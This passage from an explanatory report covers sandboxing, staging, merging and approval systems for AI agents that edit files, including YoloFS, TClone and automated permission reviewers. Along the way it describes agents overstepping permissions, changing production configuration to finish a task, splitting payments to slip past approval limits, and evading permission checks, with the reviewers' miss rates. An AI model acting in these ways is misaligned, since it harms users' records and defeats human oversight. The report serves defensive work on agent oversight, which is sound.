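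Convenience features can also let harmful software carry over between sessions on a disposable machine. SideKernel starts a new virtual machine for each session, but it copies in the user's skills and plugins from the Mac, which would include any malicious ones. Its "save" command keeps installed programs and settings for later sessions. The command runs inside the virtual machine, which Prasakis assumes a hostile agent controls, so the agent might install something harmful and save it.

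### Isolation in company deployments

Companies often avoid these problems by limiting what agents can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in regular or pilot use. Six allowed their agents only to read data. One such agent diagnoses faults in live systems and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out.

Three teams used sandboxed or simulated environments. One team's agent, which updates old code for newer software, makes and tests its changes in a copy of the real system. The changes reach the original only after automatic checks. Another team placed a layer of simplified tools between its agent and the live systems to hide the systems' internal functions.

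Read-only access keeps an agent from overwriting a ledger but doesn't stop it from leaking the contents. In the accompanying survey, 69% of deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though fewer than 30 respondents answered that question. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed prioritized output quality over security and mostly relied on these design limits for protection. The interviews took place between April and November 2025. They began with contacts in the researchers' professional network, so six in 20 is not an estimate for the whole industry.

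One team tried to give its agent exactly the same permissions as the person using it, but found this difficult because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

Such a conflict could arise in the accountant's firm, although Pan and colleagues don't describe a specific case. A trainee isn't allowed to open the payroll folder, so an agent working for the trainee can't open it either. The firm's search tool, however, runs under an account that can read every folder. When the agent searches for "salary", the tool returns passages from the payroll files, and the trainee sees figures that the folder's permissions should have hidden. The search tool is a confused deputy, even though neither the trainee nor the agent intended an attack.

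Under Microsoft's principles for Windows, an agent must never have more permissions than the user who started it. To follow that rule here, the search tool has to check the trainee's permissions for every document it returns. A separate account for the agent wouldn't be enough, because the search tool reads the files under its own account.

### How much damage a boundary can prevent

Isolation is useful because it works even when the model is wrong. *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of an agent that has to update a website and is allowed to read the production server's configuration. The agent might decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, which could take the site offline. If the policy allows only read access, the container blocks the change.

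A separate account or virtual machine doesn't protect files that the agent is allowed to change. Nick Davidov asked his agent to organise his wife's desktop, so it needed permission to move and rename her folders. Running the agent in a virtual machine with that desktop mounted inside would not have stopped it from deleting the photos.

Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents and exploits gives a rough idea of how much harm a strict boundary around the project folder could prevent. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the folder, and such a boundary could have prevented much of it. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the folder, where the agent had to work.

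If the accountant's agent has its own account, she can set its permissions for each file. She can let it read the invoices and write to the ledger without giving it access to the settings file in the same folder. A virtual machine that mounts the whole folder is harder to escape, but it exposes the bank token to the agent. For this task, the separate account may therefore protect her better.

She would have to check those permissions from time to time, because some programs save a file by replacing it with a new one, which may take on the folder's general permissions and become readable to the agent. In any of the five arrangements, an agent with permission to write to the ledger could still erase half of October's payments.

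## Staging, undoing and approving an agent's changes

Staging lets the accountant catch an agent's mistakes before they reach the live files, wherever the agent runs. The agent works as if it were changing those files, but a separate layer holds its changes until she accepts them.

### From a separate layer to a commit

Suppose the agent corrects October's ledger and deletes a duplicate invoice:

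1. The agent opens the ledger. It hasn't changed this file yet, so the staging system supplies the live version.
2. The agent writes a correction. The system copies the ledger into the separate layer and changes only the copy.
3. The agent deletes the invoice. The system hides the invoice from the agent, but the file stays in the live folder.
4. The agent lists the folder to check its work. It sees the live folder with its own changes on top.
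5. The accountant reads a diff, which is a list of the differences between the staged and live versions.
6. If she accepts the changes, the system commits them, which means that it applies them to the live folder. If she rejects them, it discards the layer.

Until the commit, the accountant's other programs read only the live files. The sync service doesn't pass on the deletion, and the accounting program calculates balances from the uncorrected ledger. If the agent starts a second copy of the accounting program inside its staged view, that copy reads the corrected ledger, so the two copies can show different balances for October.

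Staging covers only the changes that pass through the layer. If the agent asks an already running accounting program to add an entry, that program writes to the live data. Ang and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that uses a Python program and a database. Copying only the database leaves the Python program with outdated information about it, while copying only the Python program lets the agent's experiments reach the real database. A safe copy has to include everything the agent's session depends on.

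### How YoloFS stages files

After studying the 290 reports of misused files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a staging system for Linux. It sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary file system, so it catches a deletion whether the agent uses a standard command or a short Python program.

Some older staging systems store changes in a second folder with the same layout as the original, and must copy a large file's contents when an agent renames it. YoloFS stores new contents in one place and keeps a separate map of where each file's contents are. Each path in the map points to a staged file, a live file, or nothing if the agent has deleted the file. Renaming a folder of photos changes the map and leaves the photos where they are until the user commits.

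YoloFS also records every change in a journal. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees a change it didn't intend, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can find out what went wrong, and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake. Only the user can commit or discard the session.

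Staging can't undo a read, because the model has already received the file's contents, such as the bank token. YoloFS therefore checks access to sensitive files in advance. The user can give each path one of five rules: allow everything, ask about every access, ask only before writes, allow reading only, or deny all access. A rule for a folder covers its contents unless a file has its own rule. The accountant could allow access to October's folder but deny access to the settings file inside it.

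The user doesn't have to predict every file the task will need. When a command tries to open a file that requires permission, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path and the operation. The user can answer for that one access or turn the answer into a rule that takes effect from the next access. If the user doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies the access.

### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. In some tasks, the agent could foresee the damage by reading a short script. In others, the harmful instructions were several scripts deep or inside a compiled program.

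Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In one, it saw that a formatting command had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents, so it returned to the previous snapshot and only then read the script. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten of the 11 tasks. Codex asked the user every time whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but its request didn't reveal the hidden effects.

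In the other three tasks, the agent with YoloFS saw the changes and considered them normal. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. Zhong and colleagues call these cases "user-correctable", but they didn't test whether users would notice. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short, whereas a real software build can change thousands of files.

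Another test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate, although Codex did equally well. The count includes only requests that the agent had to wait for. YoloFS made no such requests inside the project folder, but somebody still has to review the staged changes before committing them. The test therefore shows that YoloFS interrupts people less often, but it doesn't show whether YoloFS saves them work overall.

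The system added little delay. Reading and writing a large staged file was within 2% of the normal speed. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the main added delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Nobody could check that many files by hand, so human review time is a tighter limit than computing time.

### A three-way merge of the ledger

Once the agent has its own copy of the ledger, it no longer sees the payments the accountant adds to the live one. A commit that replaces the live ledger with the staged copy would erase those payments, which is the lost update described earlier. YoloFS commits a staged file by installing it at its original path, and Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

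A three-way merge can combine the two versions by comparing both with the version they started from. If only one party changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both made the same change, it keeps the change once. If they made different changes to the same row, it reports a conflict.

Suppose the agent raises the paper supplier's bill from 300 to 350, while the accountant raises the courier's from 200 to 250. Each also updates the total, which this ledger stores as an ordinary number.

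| Row | Starting version | Agent's version | Accountant's version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 300 | 350 | 300 | 350 |
| Courier | 200 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Rent | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The merge needs the starting version to determine whether 300 or 350 is the newer amount for paper. It combines both corrections and reports no conflict, but the total is wrong. The three bills add up to 1,100, but the merged total is 1,050 because both parties had changed it to that figure.

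A formula would fix this total once the spreadsheet recalculated it, but it wouldn't help if the agent and the accountant had each added a row for the same missing payment. The merge would keep both rows, and the formula would count the payment twice. The system therefore needs to check the whole merged ledger before it commits anything, for instance by recalculating totals and looking for repeated invoice numbers.

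Suppose the agent changes the paper bill to 350 and the accountant changes it to 320. The merge can't determine which is right. Keeping whichever version arrived last would silently erase the other, so the system has to show her both amounts. She might then find that the agent overlooked a discount.

She may also add another payment while deciding, so the final commit should be a conditional write. If the write fails, the system has to merge again.

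### Changes to documents in StagedWorkspace

Many merge tools compare lines of text, which doesn't work for a spreadsheet file. StagedWorkspace, the system Hua and colleagues built for office documents, shows changes in a form that suits each file type. It lists changed rows and cells in a spreadsheet and changed slides in a presentation. For formats it can't compare in detail, it shows the file before and after.

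The system's journal records who made each change, which file it affects and a fingerprint of the file from before the change. If the live file no longer matches the fingerprint, the system marks the change as outdated and leaves it for the agent or a reviewer to resolve. The system applies the changes a reviewer accepts and can undo them later by applying the opposite changes.

Like a version check, the fingerprint reacts even to unrelated changes. If the accountant corrects the courier's bill, the agent's change to the paper bill counts as outdated, whereas a merge by row would accept both changes.

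Hua and colleagues tested whether agents did better when they could see a diff of their own changes before submitting them. They used 57 file-editing tasks and scored the results out of 100.

| Model | Without the diff | With the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.1 | 51.9 |

All three models scored higher with the diff, though 57 tasks are too few to establish the size of the benefit. The agents read these diffs themselves, so the results don't show how well a person would review them.

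### Copies of a running desktop

Staged files don't include unsaved work, such as payments the accountant has typed into an open ledger. TClone, from Huang and colleagues, forks the whole desktop, creating a second running copy that starts in the same state and then changes independently.

TClone briefly pauses the desktop, records its running programs and recreates them in a separate container. At first, the two copies share memory and files. When a program in one copy changes something, TClone gives that copy its own version of the changed part. Each desktop has its own windows, cursor and clipboard, so the agent can work in one while the accountant uses the other.

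This sharing saves time and memory. With 16 copies running, TClone took about 10 seconds to make a copy and used about 9 GB of memory. CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving and restoring programs, took more than 50 seconds and used about 14 GB. Agents completed whole tasks up to 1.5 times faster with TClone than with CRIU, and up to 1.9 times faster than with virtual machines.

When the agent finishes, the user can adopt its entire desktop or merge its files into their own. A policy or a person has to resolve conflicting files. The contents of a running program are harder to combine, and TClone can only replace one version with the other. If the accountant has kept typing into her open spreadsheet, adopting the agent's version would discard her unsaved entries. Huang and colleagues measured speed and memory but did not measure how well merges preserved people's work.

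TClone also requires a modified Linux kernel and a container to run the person's own desktop. It is a research system that the accountant could not install on her laptop today.

Databases may need their own copying system. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on tasks in which agents try out many alternatives, and none completed the full benchmark. Neon completed only 3% of the steps in one 1,000-step test because of limits on simultaneous copies. An accountant who reviews one set of changes at a time would put far less demand on the database.

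### Messages, payments and leaked secrets

A forked desktop can include the accountant's browser logins, so an agent working in the copy could still send real email from her account. TClone closes connections to outside services when it copies a desktop, but the agent can open new ones. Huang and colleagues state that TClone can't undo emails or payments. They suggest restricting the copy's network access, holding back outside actions until the user commits, or asking for approval first.

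| Agent's action | Protection beforehand | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a ledger entry | Stage the change | Restore the old entry, although somebody may have acted on the new one |
| Sends an email | Hold it in an outbox | Send a correction, although the recipient keeps the original |
| Pays a supplier | Hold the payment until the accountant approves it | Ask for a refund, which the recipient may refuse |
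| Sends the bank token to a stranger | Keep the token out of the agent's reach | Cancel the token, although the stranger may already have used it |

Holding an action back works well when the agent doesn't need the result. The agent can write ten payment reminders and leave them in the outbox for the accountant to check. But if it needs the bank's reply to a request, it has to send the request first. A held reminder can also become outdated if the client pays in the meantime, so the system should check the ledger again before releasing it.

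The remedies in the last column are compensating actions, which counteract an effect without erasing it. For example, accountants who find a mistake in a posted entry usually add a reversing entry and keep both in the ledger. A payment to the wrong supplier needs a refund and an entry that records it. If the supplier has closed the account, a compensating action may be impossible.

Undoing only the local part of a task can create a new error. Suppose the agent pays a supplier immediately but stages the ledger entry for that payment. If the accountant rejects the entry, her ledger no longer matches her bank account. The system should hold the payment too and show her both together. The bank may still refuse the payment after she approves, so the system has to handle that case, for example by marking the entry as pending until the bank confirms.

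Approval also has to cover the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports simulated attacks in which an agent split one payment into many small ones. Because no single payment was large enough to require approval, the attack always succeeded unless the policy limited the total over a period, in which case it always failed.

### Why people approve without reading

Most coding agents ask for permission by showing the command they want to run, but the command may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative permission requests were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports.

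Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. To replace one word in a file, Codex asked the user to approve a script with several steps and checks. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted would have allowed edits to any file, not just the one in the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

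Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request, though nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

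This is strong evidence that people stop reading, though the exact rate may not apply to the accountant. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. The accountant would have more reason to be careful with her clients' records, but would also find it harder than a programmer to recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check does better.

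Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action.

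According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each command. A person can interrupt a long calculation that is going wrong, but probably not a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

### Automated permission checks

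Claude Code and Codex can both use a second model to approve or reject an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system decides which of an agent's actions to allow. Tools that only read data and changes to files inside the project folder run without a check. For most other actions, such as typed commands and web requests, a model first applies a fast filter for possible danger, then examines any flagged action again with more careful reasoning. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps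 out most injected text.

If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI reports that Codex's version, Auto-review, stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. Most actions run inside the sandbox without a review, and the reviewing model approves about 99% of the rest. Requests to operate an application on the screen still go to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figures for how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches.

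| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86.4% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 9.7% |

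All these figures come from the developers. The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of those misses, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit the agent to erase the work's history.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic writes that auto mode is much safer than running without permission checks, but doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

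Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because users chose their own approval mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If people tend to keep manual approval for their riskiest work, manually approved sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

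*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, in part because some harmful file edits skipped the check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and hard to judge, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work.

Anthropic justifies the exemption for project files on the grounds that programmers can review changes to them in their version history. But if the accountant's ledger is in the project folder and she keeps no version history, the agent could replace a correct payment with a wrong one without any check, and she would have no easy way to undo it.

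### Review of accumulated changes

The accountant could let the agent finish and then review its changes, instead of approving each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for permission. It concludes that diffs and plans give people the most information, while most requests in current products show only a raw command.

| | Approval before each action | Review of accumulated changes |
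|---|---|---|
| What the accountant sees | A command or a click | The changed rows and files |
| Number of decisions | Possibly hundreds | One or a few, each with more to read |
| Main weakness | She may approve without reading | She may skim a long list of changes |
| Sent messages, payments and leaks | Can stop them | Comes too late, unless the system has held them back |

Suppose the agent uses 40 commands to make 12 corrections to the ledger, and one correction replaces a supplier's bank account number with the false one from the malicious invoice. All 40 commands could look normal. A 12-row diff shows the new account number next to the old one, so the accountant is more likely to notice the change.

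People seem to engage more with a summary than with individual commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger when reviewing plans. Unlike a diff, a plan also describes what the agent intends to do rather than what it has done.

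A good review screen would put the riskiest changes first, such as new account numbers and deleted files, and group the routine ones. It would also show how separate actions combine, which is the idea behind *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The accountant might reasonably let her agent export a client list and, an hour later, copy a folder to a site she shares with a supplier. She would probably object to the copying if the screen showed that the folder now contained the list.
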